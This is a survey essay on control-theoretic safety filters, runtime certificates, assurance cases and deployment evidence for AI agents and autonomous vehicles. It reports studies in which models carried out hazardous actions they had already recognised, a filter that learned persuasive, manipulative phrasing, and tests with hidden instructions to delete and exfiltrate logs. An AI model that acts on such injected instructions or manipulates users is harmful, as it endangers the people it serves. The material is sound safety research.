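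The rest of the budget requires a Lyapunov function for each mode, and therefore a model of the plant and a list of the modes, which engineers often lack. Meeting these requirements is realistic for a drone with five prepared controllers. But if an agent writes a new controller during operation, nobody has a value of $\mu$ for it, so the system must verify the controller before using it. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that their constants may be hard to establish for language models, and they set errors in interpreting instructions to zero. Many software tasks also have no obvious energy function. When an agent is booking a trip, for example, it is unclear what quantity should be falling, or how fast a rewritten instruction changes the goal.

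Several agents can share one budget without information about how much is left. If one adapts parameters and another switches controllers, each may stay within a limit that would be safe if it acted alone, while their combined changes exceed it. Eslami and Yu suggest either dividing the budget among the agents or adding a supervisor, but leave the method to later work.

### Governing groups of agents

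In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) propose a broader scheme for companies that run many AI agents. It applies control theory to single agents, complex adaptive systems theory to groups of agents, cybernetics to human supervision, and the methods of large-scale software operations to the whole fleet.

For groups, they want each failure to cause fewer than one further failure on average. If each failure causes 0.5 more, one initial failure leads to an average of two in total, and at 0.9 it leads to ten. For the fleet, they set an error budget. If 99.9% of decisions must be acceptable, 100,000 decisions allow 100 bad ones, and the agents lose autonomy as they use up that allowance. The error budget creates a second feedback loop like the homeostat's, but it responds to poor performance by involving people instead of trying random settings.

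Their argument about supervision is less convincing. They conclude from the law of requisite variety that unaided human oversight must fail, because agents can behave in far more ways than people can respond. But one response can sometimes deal with many disturbances, as the spring on the dial did. A stop button can halt thousands of kinds of misbehaviour, as long as someone presses it in time and stopping is safe.

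Telukunta and colleagues offer three studies as evidence. In the first, they classified 62 publicly documented failures of AI agents. They had expected a substantial share to originate in groups of agents or in human supervision, but they assigned only nine to these categories and 52 to single agents. They attribute this partly to their rule of assigning each failure to the earliest layer that could have stopped it. In 51 cases, they also found a contributing problem in at least one other layer.

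Language models did the initial coding, and the first author settled disagreements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.83 between two prompts to the same model and 0.64 between models from two companies. This reasonable agreement shows that the categories are usable, but not that the recommended controls would have prevented the failures, because an investigator can say of almost any incident that better supervision might have caught it.

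The second study found that none of 22 commercial and open-source tools fully covered interactions between agents, and only three covered them partly. In the third, all 35 publicly described company deployments scored in the lowest of five maturity bands. Management of interactions was the weakest layer, scoring zero in every deployment, although the researchers had predicted that human supervision would usually be the weakest. They counted anything a company had not published as absent, so the scores may reflect what companies disclose as much as what they do.

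The framework's highest maturity level requires companies to certify all four layers together and renew the certification after changes. Telukunta and colleagues say that their equations state conditions for good governance rather than derive results, and that some quantities, including the risk from interactions, are hard to estimate. A company could follow the framework and still have no proof that its agents will remain stable after their next change.

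## Safety filters and proofs for language-model agents

A language model can operate in a feedback loop, receiving and sending only text. A shopping agent, for example, reads a web page as text, replies with the number of a button to click, and then reads the resulting page. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes such loops in control-theoretic terms. The plant is the world outside the model, including the user's bank account and sometimes the user. Software or a person turns the model's text into an action that changes the plant, and the model reads only a written description of the result. Its estimate of the plant's state is whatever its internal representation retains from the recent text.

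Many existing guardrails for language models are classifiers that flag text that looks harmful. Pandya and colleagues instead define failure by the effects of the agent's actions. If a shopping agent has to stay within a budget, its safety margin is the budget minus the total in the cart. The reply "7" may remove an item on one page and buy one on another, so a classifier can't determine from the reply alone whether the action is safe.

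### A game between a person and an AI

Bajcsy and Fisac developed the theory behind this work in 2024, for loops in which a person acts too. They distinguish a person's values, which an AI should promote as far as it can, from needs such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, which it must never violate. The AI can't know what the person will do next, so, as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, an imaginary opponent chooses the worst of a set of plausible actions. If $z_t$ is the AI's internal state at time $t$ and $\ell$ is the margin, the value of the game is

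$$V(z_0) = \max_{\text{AI}}\ \min_{\text{person}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(z_t).$$

Suppose an assistant pays bills from an account that must never fall below \$500. The balance is \$1,300, payday is ten days away, and the user spends at most \$60 a day. In the worst case the user spends \$600 before payday, so the value, meaning the worst-case margin above the minimum, is \$200. Paying a \$300 bill today would not break the rule immediately, but it could make a shortfall unavoidable. A filter would let the assistant pay a \$200 bill but make it postpone the \$300 one.

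Bajcsy and Fisac prove that, with any main model, such a filter keeps the AI out of every state that the AI classifies as a failure. The proof assumes that the monitor is accurate, that the loop starts in a state the monitor rates as safe, and that the person's actions stay within the assumed set. The method doesn't require estimates of how likely each human response is, and it protects unusual users as well as typical ones. Better AI should also help, since a more accurate model of human behaviour can rule out more implausible actions and leave the assistant more freedom.

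The result depends heavily on the assumed set. If the user might spend \$100 a day, the value in the example is −\$200, and if the user might spend any amount, no balance is safe. The theorem also covers only failures that the AI recognises. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that an AI could learn people's needs from designers' rules, common sense, direct feedback and observation. As evidence they call anecdotal, they showed GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot told a child to microwave popcorn in a bowl covered with a plate, and the model identified several ways the child might have been hurt.

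There is also a gap between the theorem and their equation for computing $V$, which averages over what the AI may observe next. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of leading to a value of 10 and a 10% chance of leading to certain failure, with a value of −5. The average is 8.5, so a filter using this equation would allow the action. Using the worst observation instead of the average would close the gap but make the filter more cautious. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, because nobody can clearly define the limits of a learned model's uncertainty.

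### Perrier's case for formal control theory

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that control theory should be central to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Many safety results concern one model under one set of tests, so researchers can't say whether the results apply to the next model or what happens when two safety measures operate together. A control engineer specifies a model of the plant (the system being controlled), the size of the disturbances and the property to be guaranteed, so others can check when the result applies. Control theory also has methods for plants that engineers know only roughly.

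Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from chips and system software through training and outputs to groups of agents and society. A change in one layer alters the plant that other layers must control. Poor training data, for example, can undermine a good output filter. Perrier wants each layer to have a stated guarantee that designers of the next layer can rely on.

One worked example links training to behaviour. Let $w_t$ be a model's weights, $u_t$ the update that training applies, and $y_t$ a score such as the toxicity of the output:

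$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^\top w_t + v_t.$$

Here $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are random noise, and $c$ is a known list of numbers. Perrier applies standard theory to find the best update and to estimate the weights from the score. But developers can read a model's weights exactly. They don't know how the weights determine behaviour, and the example assumes this knowledge by treating $c$ as known.

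The estimator also fails within the example. The score always measures the same combination of weights, so if training noise independently affects other combinations, uncertainty about them grows without limit. In that case, the steady-state estimator Perrier specifies doesn't exist. Perrier calls this a toy model. The mistake shows that these equations are far from guaranteeing anything about a real model's outputs, but it doesn't refute the argument for stating assumptions precisely.

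### The ReGuard experiments

Pandya and colleagues built a filter called ReGuard by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, in simulators. For each action $a$, it learns a safety value $Q(z,a)$, roughly the smallest margin that will follow if it takes over afterwards and does its best:

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell' + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell',\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell'$ and $z'$ are the margin and internal state after the action, and $\gamma = 0.99$ is a discount factor that helps training converge. The monitor uses $Q$ to reject actions with negative values, and the recovery policy uses the same $Q$ to pick the action with the highest value.

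In the driving test, a car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles. Every half second, the model reads a description of the car's position and surroundings and chooses to steer left, right or straight. The table compares policies that drove the whole way.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Small model rewarded for copying that policy | 81.9% | 16.2% |
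| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small model rewarded by a language-model judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Using only text, ReGuard came within eight percentage points of the policy with perfect information. That policy still failed in 13.2% of runs, probably in part because the car can't brake and some runs started too close to an obstacle. GPT-5 and GPT-4o had no training on this task, so comparing them with ReGuard shows the value of training on outcomes more than it shows that ReGuard is better in general.

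ReGuard was much less reliable as a monitor than as a driver. It correctly classified as safe 99% of the actions from which it could recover, but it rejected only 56% of the actions that led to failure even with ReGuard in control. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates its own ability to recover.

In the shopping test, an agent could remove at most five items from a cart before checkout and had to get the total under \$50. ReGuard and GPT-4o both succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. The untrained version of ReGuard's base model succeeded with five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An ordinary program that removed the most expensive items first would solve every cart that can be solved, so this test provides little evidence about whether the task needs a learned filter.

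In the third test, ReGuard acted as a backseat driver, advising another language model that played the human driver. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering choice, so it only had to phrase the advice persuasively. When ReGuard gave advice only if its monitor detected danger, the simulated human's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. The rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6% for a second simulated human, which was instructed to do the opposite of any advice that did not sound urgent. ReGuard adapted to it by stressing the danger and writing its advice in capitals. The same training could teach a system to manipulate people, a risk that Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge.

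### Refusal and recovery

A guardrail that only refuses actions lets the controlled system continue as it was. For example, a moving car keeps moving, and an overfull shopping cart still goes to checkout. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore treats a safe stop as a form of recovery, which requires more than suppressing the current action.

Recovery also has to begin early enough. The car in the driving test travels 5 m per step and has a turning radius of 12 m. If an obstacle with a radius of 10 m lies directly ahead, the car must start turning at least 8.4 m from its edge to avoid it. A classifier that only checks whether the next step would cause a crash lets the car go straight until it is within 5 m, which is too late to avoid the obstacle by turning.

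Pandya and colleagues trained a version of LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, to predict crashes one step ahead. Adding the recovery policy that had succeeded 81.9% of the time hardly helped, because the classifier triggered it too late. Without a recovery policy, LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused, and it reached the goal no more often than the unprotected drivers. ReGuard had the highest success rate with each of the three language models it protected.

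All the language models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 11 laboratory and household tasks without a filter. Each instruction was harmless, but the scene contained a hazard. In one task, an operator asks for everything that needs cooling to be put in a reagent-only fridge, and one item is a *Salmonella* culture. Alt presented each task in six ways, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm.

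Models chose or carried out the hazardous action in 14% of chat episodes and 47% of episodes with the simulated arm. The increase came from the three models with downloadable weights, whose rates rose from 2%, 12% and 42% to 80%, 80% and 90%. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 varied between 11% and 31% without a trend. In 73% of all unsafe episodes, the model had identified the hazard before acting. In one episode, a model noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, decided to mention this in its final report, and then poured the bleach.

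Stopping and telling someone was the right response in these tasks, because nothing got worse while the robot waited. Alt also tested versions of the tasks that could be finished safely. When controlling the robot, the GPT models used the safe method in 16% of episodes and declined or asked a question in the rest. Claude Fable 5.2 used it in 53%. Even the safest current models therefore often stop when they could complete the task safely, although 11 tasks with one simulated arm can't show how common this is elsewhere.

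### Learned values and proofs

ReGuard's value function $Q$ resembles the grid-based one in the section on stability and safety, but a computer can check the grid calculation at every point. ReGuard learns $Q$ from the situations in its training and estimates it for the rest. A driving description has about 370 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), each drawn from a vocabulary of 128,256. That allows about $10^{1890}$ different texts, and nobody has a method for checking $Q$ on all the meaningful ones.

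Perfect training would not be enough either. Suppose a crash is unavoidable after ten steps, each with a margin of 10, and the crash has a margin of −1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula gives about +0.05, so it rates a doomed state as safe. (The driving test used a version that also measures progress to the goal, for which discounting makes the value more cautious.)

Pandya and colleagues state that ReGuard has no formal guarantee, though engineers could add a statistical one afterwards with methods such as conformal prediction. They measured the 56% figure by letting ReGuard take over after each proposed action in the simulator and checking whether it could avoid failure. Both this check and the training need a simulator that reports harm reliably, which is still hard to provide for many language-model agent tasks. ReGuard must also be retrained for each specification. *Towards General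 Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) relaxes this last limit with a robot filter that takes its constraint in words, such as which object to avoid, though the evidence for it also comes from trials.

Agents that act through a short list of software tools allow a real proof. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, reduce the agent's situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether it has permission to write files and whether someone has confirmed the change. Logs show how often each tool call leads from one situation to another. The filter then calculates the worst probability of harm within $k$ calls:

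$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_a\ \max_q\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

Here $a$ is any permitted call, $q$ is any set of outcome probabilities consistent with the logs, and $\bar V_0$ is 1 for harmful situations and 0 for others. The filter forbids calls until the result is within a chosen limit. The limit then holds, with a stated confidence such as 95%, for every language model behind the filter, including future ones. The logs don't need to contain accidents, because the calculation uses worst-case probabilities for calls with too little data.

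On a small grid whose true probabilities were known, the filter certified a risk of at most 7.2%, and the exact worst case was 0.9%. Baheri and Wei then tested it in a simulated file system with a scripted agent and six configurations of small models from the older Qwen2.5 family. Some episodes contained hidden instructions to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, up to 84.7% of a model's episodes ended in harm, compared with none of the 1,050 episodes run with it. One model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% because the filter blocked a premature change of permissions and prompted the model to choose again, and the model then returned to the confirmation step it had skipped.

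The certified risk in the file system was zero to two decimal places, so the filter had in effect blocked every listed route to harm, as the supervisor did when it kept the robot out of an unlatched doorway. Very small non-zero risks would be harder to certify. With 100 combinations of situation and call, two outcomes each and 95% confidence, 4,000 observations of a call leave its outcome probabilities uncertain by about 3.2 percentage points. Reducing that uncertainty to one in a million would take about four trillion observations by the same formula.

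The proof also assumes that the chosen facts contain everything about the past that affects what a call will do. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical test detected the omission, but they stress that passing such a test can't prove a list complete. Their facts also leave out file contents, so an agent that obtained confirmation and then wrote the wrong data would count as successful.

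### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues generalise this kind of argument to AI systems of any ability. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. In Baheri and Wei's filter, the range of outcome probabilities is the world model, the limit on harm is the specification, and the calculation of $\bar V$ serves as the verifier.

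The proposal is attractive mainly because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A powerful but untrusted AI could write the plan and the proof, and a small, well-understood program could check them. People would still have to judge whether the world model and specification were right.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme to develop these ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the original design, which included a language for writing world models and specifications, software for checking proofs, and six teams studying how to align the specifications with society's values. In November 2025, ARIA said it had stopped the planned second phase of its machine-learning work because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway (ARIA, 2025).

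Nora Ammann has taken over from Dalrymple as director, and ARIA expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is also putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the correctness of widely used software and hardware, including software that contains AI agents. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the original aim was to show that frontier AI could have economic impact in business- and safety-critical domains. Software is a better place to start because a program's code already describes precisely what it does, although people still have to specify what it should do.

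### Models of people and society

No comparable description exists for people. A proof that an AI adviser will not harm a country's economy would need a model of how millions of people respond to its advice, and they may respond differently once they know an AI is giving it. Perrier reports a related objection from complexity researchers, who argue that the most important behaviour of AI systems emerges from interactions that simplified models can't capture.

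Perrier replies that control theory was designed for uncertainty. Engineers can allow for random disturbances or a range of possible plants, and even an approximate model may yield a useful limit on risk. But these methods require a defensible limit on the model's error, or at least the probabilities of the disturbances. Engineers can measure how slippery a road gets, but nobody has a similar measurement of how wrong a model of public opinion might be.

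Bajcsy and Fisac propose using generative models trained on large records of human behaviour to predict what people might plausibly do. This could produce much better sets of behaviours than engineers write by hand, especially for short, familiar interactions. But if the same language model runs the assistant and predicts its users, any reaction it fails to predict will be missing from both the assistant's planning and the set of predicted behaviours. *Towards Safe World Models* similarly warns about filters that share corrupted inputs with the planner they supervise.

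A third reply is to prove a narrower property. The bill-paying assistant's designers could prove, using only a model of the bank's ledger, that it never makes a payment that takes the account below \$500. They would not need to predict the user's behaviour, but they also could not promise that the user will have \$500 left on payday. ARIA's projects on containing agents follow the same approach, since they concern software whose behaviour engineers can specify. Such a proof could show that an agent can't send an email without permission, but it would not cover an agent that persuades someone to send the email for it.

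## Building a case for deployment

A proof that an agent never overdraws an account, or that a car can always stop in time, covers one property of one part of a system. A regulator has to judge the whole system, including its sensors, the people around it and any dangers that nobody thought to cover with a proof. Developers therefore need to work out what could go wrong, then combine their proofs, tests and operating records into an argument that each danger is under control.

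### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. On this view, accidents happen when a system's controllers (software, people or organisations) fail to keep its behaviour within safe limits. This can happen because a component breaks, or because components that all work as designed are dangerous in combination. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile, as the test plan required. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile from a better position instead. The software was designed to make such substitutions, but apparently nobody involved knew this.

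Leveson's method for finding such dangers is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Thomas (2024) illustrates it with a lander whose computer controls its descent thruster. Leveson and Thomas describe a real case, the Mars Polar Lander. Its computer had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground, to avoid damage. The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is a wrecked lander. A hazard is a state that can lead to a loss, such as falling without thrust or standing on the ground with the engines firing.
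2. Draw the control loop. The computer sends commands to the engines and receives touchdown signals from sensors in the legs. It also stores a belief about whether the lander is on the ground, which STPA calls its process model.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. Analysts take each command and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, omit it or mistime it. Shutting down the engines is dangerous in the air, and so is failing to shut them down promptly after landing.
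4. Look for causes. The computer might shut down the engines in the air because of a false touchdown signal or a badly written rule. The engines might also stop without a command.

The Mars Polar Lander's legs produced false touchdown signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements didn't mention it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running then. The programmers had started it early to even out the processor's workload. The computer shut down the engines 40 m above the surface. Even from rest, a 40 m fall in Martian gravity ends at about 17 m/s.

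An analyst who found this cause could add a requirement to discard any touchdown signal from before the legs finished unfolding. Abdulkhaleq's thesis automates part of this work by translating unsafe scenarios into temporal logic formulas, which engineers can use to check a design and generate tests. The formulas must be worded carefully, because the lost lander would have satisfied a rule that the computer shuts down the engines only when it has registered a touchdown.

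### Adding up failure rates

Older methods estimate how often each component fails and combine the results. Suppose a lander has five critical parts, each with a 0.1% chance of failing during the descent. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one part fails is about 0.5%. This figure doesn't cover the accident above, because the sensors, computer and engines all worked as specified, and a better sensor of the same type would not have prevented it.

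Combining failure rates can also mislead when one fault causes another. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with fans to clear smoke after a battery malfunction. If the smoke system failed independently of the battery on one flight in 1,000, only one battery malfunction in 1,000 would leave smoke in the aircraft. In a 2013 incident, however, the battery malfunction also cut power to the unit that controlled the smoke valves. The manufacturer had estimated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

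Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparative studies, STPA found every cause that the older methods found, and many more. But they are promoting their own method, and finding more causes does not prove that the list is complete. STPA also gives no probabilities, so engineers still need failure rates for parts that wear out, such as brakes.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Its authors divide a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on evidence that an examiner can inspect. Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle on dry roads at up to 20 m/s. Part of its case might look like this:

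| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The safety filter always leaves room to stop | A proof that assumes braking of at least 5 m/s² | A pedestrian who steps out within the stopping distance |
| The brakes achieve 5 m/s² | Track tests and maintenance records | Worn tyres or spilled oil |
| Distance readings are at most 2 m too long | Errors recorded on representative drives | Fog or a low sun |
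| The shuttle stops operating when roads are wet | Tests of its rain sensor | A burst water main on a dry day |

The proof in the first row depends on the claims in the next two. If the track tests used new tyres but the shuttle runs on worn ones, the argument would fail even if the proof and the test results were both correct. Doubts about individual claims also add up, so if each of the four claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

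*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the June 2026 workshop report, lists combining different kinds of evidence as an open problem. Engineers have no agreed way to calculate overall confidence from a proof, a simulation and a field trial, or to make sure that all three concern the same property.

Different kinds of evidence can at least expose one another's mistakes, as when simulation revealed the dropped table legs that a proof had left out. The workshop report describes another case, in which researchers wrote 20 requirements for an existing design of a robot arm for catching debris in orbit. They combined proofs about the software with monitors that checked it as it ran, and the monitors detected faults the researchers had deliberately introduced. Tests on a physical rig also showed that some requirements ran into the limits of real hardware, though they had seemed satisfactory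 in simulation.

Leahy and colleagues describe assurance cases as a shift from complying with general rules to making an argument about a particular system. This suits unusual systems, but it gives examiners more to judge, and a developer can leave out an inconvenient hazard. Examiners therefore need to look for missing claims as well as check the stated ones.

Changes to a system can invalidate its assurance case, just as they can invalidate a proof. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics, therefore ties every claim to a particular machine, task and environment. Leahy and colleagues suggest that a system could track its own assurance case and warn users when changes weaken it. Deciding how to respond is harder. A monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but something else has to decide whether the car should brake earlier, avoid certain roads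 or stop altogether.

### Licences for machines

Certification is an independent body's decision that a system complies with regulations. Many of those regulations rely on a human operator's common sense. Leahy and colleagues point out that people expect one another to act reasonably, but engineers struggle to write down what "reasonable" means for a machine.

Michael Fisher and colleagues have proposed starting from the licence held by the person whom the machine will replace. Developers would ask what examiners test, which abilities they take for granted, which laws apply and when an operator may justifiably break them, and what assumptions about the user are built into the controls. A written exam can show that a pilot understands the rules, but software could store every answer without being able to apply the rules, so examiners would have to test it in realistic scenarios. Developers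 of an autonomous aircraft also have to specify abilities that no pilot's exam tests, such as noticing that a wing has come off.

Their framework also divides an autonomous system into three layers:

- **Reactions** are feedback control, such as an autopilot holding a heading.
- **Rules** are explicit instructions for normal situations, such as the rules of the air.
- **Principles** cover situations in which no rule applies or the machine should break one. A drone that is about to crash should enter forbidden airspace over empty land if the alternative is to come down in a town.

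Engineers can apply control theory to the first layer and model checking to the second. The third is the hardest to certify because regulators would have to say which principles take priority. They can record those priorities in the framework, but it offers no basis for choosing them. Regulators would also have to specify how much useful work they expect, since an air traffic system could prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft.

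### What current standards allow

Several standards already give proof or run-time assurance a role.

| Field | Standard | Role of proof or run-time assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software | DO-178C with its supplement DO-333 | Developers can replace some tests with formal analysis |
| Unmanned aircraft | ASTM F3269 | A verified filter can contain a complex function that developers have not fully verified |
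| Electronic safety systems in general | IEC 61508 | Recommends formal methods at all but the lowest safety level |
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262, adapted from IEC 61508 | Includes formal verification among its methods |
| Driverless vehicles | UL 4600 | Requires a safety case but leaves the choice of evidence largely to developers |
| Autonomous machines, including robots | IEEE 7009 | Gives guidance on fail-safe design |

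Standards for robots that work beside people also contain limits that a monitor can check. In one example from the workshop report, researchers used such limits to monitor the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker in a simulated warehouse.

A developer who follows one of these standards still has to choose the right property to prove. DO-333 might help to show that a lander's code meets its requirements, but the Mars Polar Lander's requirements were themselves incomplete. The workshop report describes existing standards and assurance frameworks as poorly suited to systems that adapt, learn and work in open environments. Its timetable puts templates for evidence within the next ten years and broad acceptance by regulators more than 20 years away. Regulators have already allowed driverless taxis onto public roads, and much of the case for deploying them now relies on operating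 records.

### How many miles without a death

Like other tests of the real machine, operating records cover whatever the designers' models left out, but measuring rare failures takes an enormous amount of driving. For example, a company would need that much driving to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars have a lower death rate than American drivers, whose rate is roughly 1.09 per 100 million miles.

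If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of none in $m$ miles is $e^{-rm}$. The company needs enough miles that cars with a rate of exactly 1.09 would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a death:

$$e^{-rm} = 0.05, \qquad m = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

The test requires a fleet to drive 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million miles if one person dies. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

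Unlike a proof, evidence from miles driven accumulates only while people are exposed to the risk. The miles also come from particular roads and software versions. If every major update reset the count to zero, a fleet might never reach 275 million miles.

### Waymo's record and its freeway suspension

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the largest record to examine. Its analysis covered over 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. The company calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. It also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 95%. Those figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

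The evidence about deaths is weaker. The five cities' mileage totals 271.3 million, just short of the 275 million in the calculation. That calculation also assumes no deaths, and the category "serious injury or worse" combines deaths with serious injuries.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general picture. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But in Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

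Records can also omit a type of road. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets, so it provides little evidence about freeways. By November 2026, the company had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

The freeway problem first appeared in April, when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones on six occasions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo reported these events to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It gave two possible causes, which may have acted together. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too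 much priority to avoiding other hazards. In STPA's terms, the first is a wrong process model and the second is a fault in the rule for choosing actions. Either could lead to the same unsafe control action, and correcting one would not correct the other.

Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software to address both causes, and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another active construction closure, on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). That month a Waymo car also tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were trying to block a freeway. On 11 November, California ordered the company off the state's freeways, calling the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways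 following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. It said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo's good record is compatible with the suspension because entering a construction zone without hitting anyone doesn't add to the count of injury crashes. Even if one of the incursions had seriously injured a worker, the total would have risen from about three serious crashes to four, and the reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%. The overall rate is useful to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human driver, but a worker in a closed lane needs to know how often the cars enter closed lanes. Calculating that requires a count of the closures the cars have encountered.

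Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, it must give the state enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. The formula used for deaths also applies to this narrower claim. If the cars handled 300 varied closures without a mistake, and the trials were independent and representative, the company could say with 95% confidence that they fail at fewer than 1% of closures. At that rate, a fleet that encountered 100 closures a day could still enter almost one a day.
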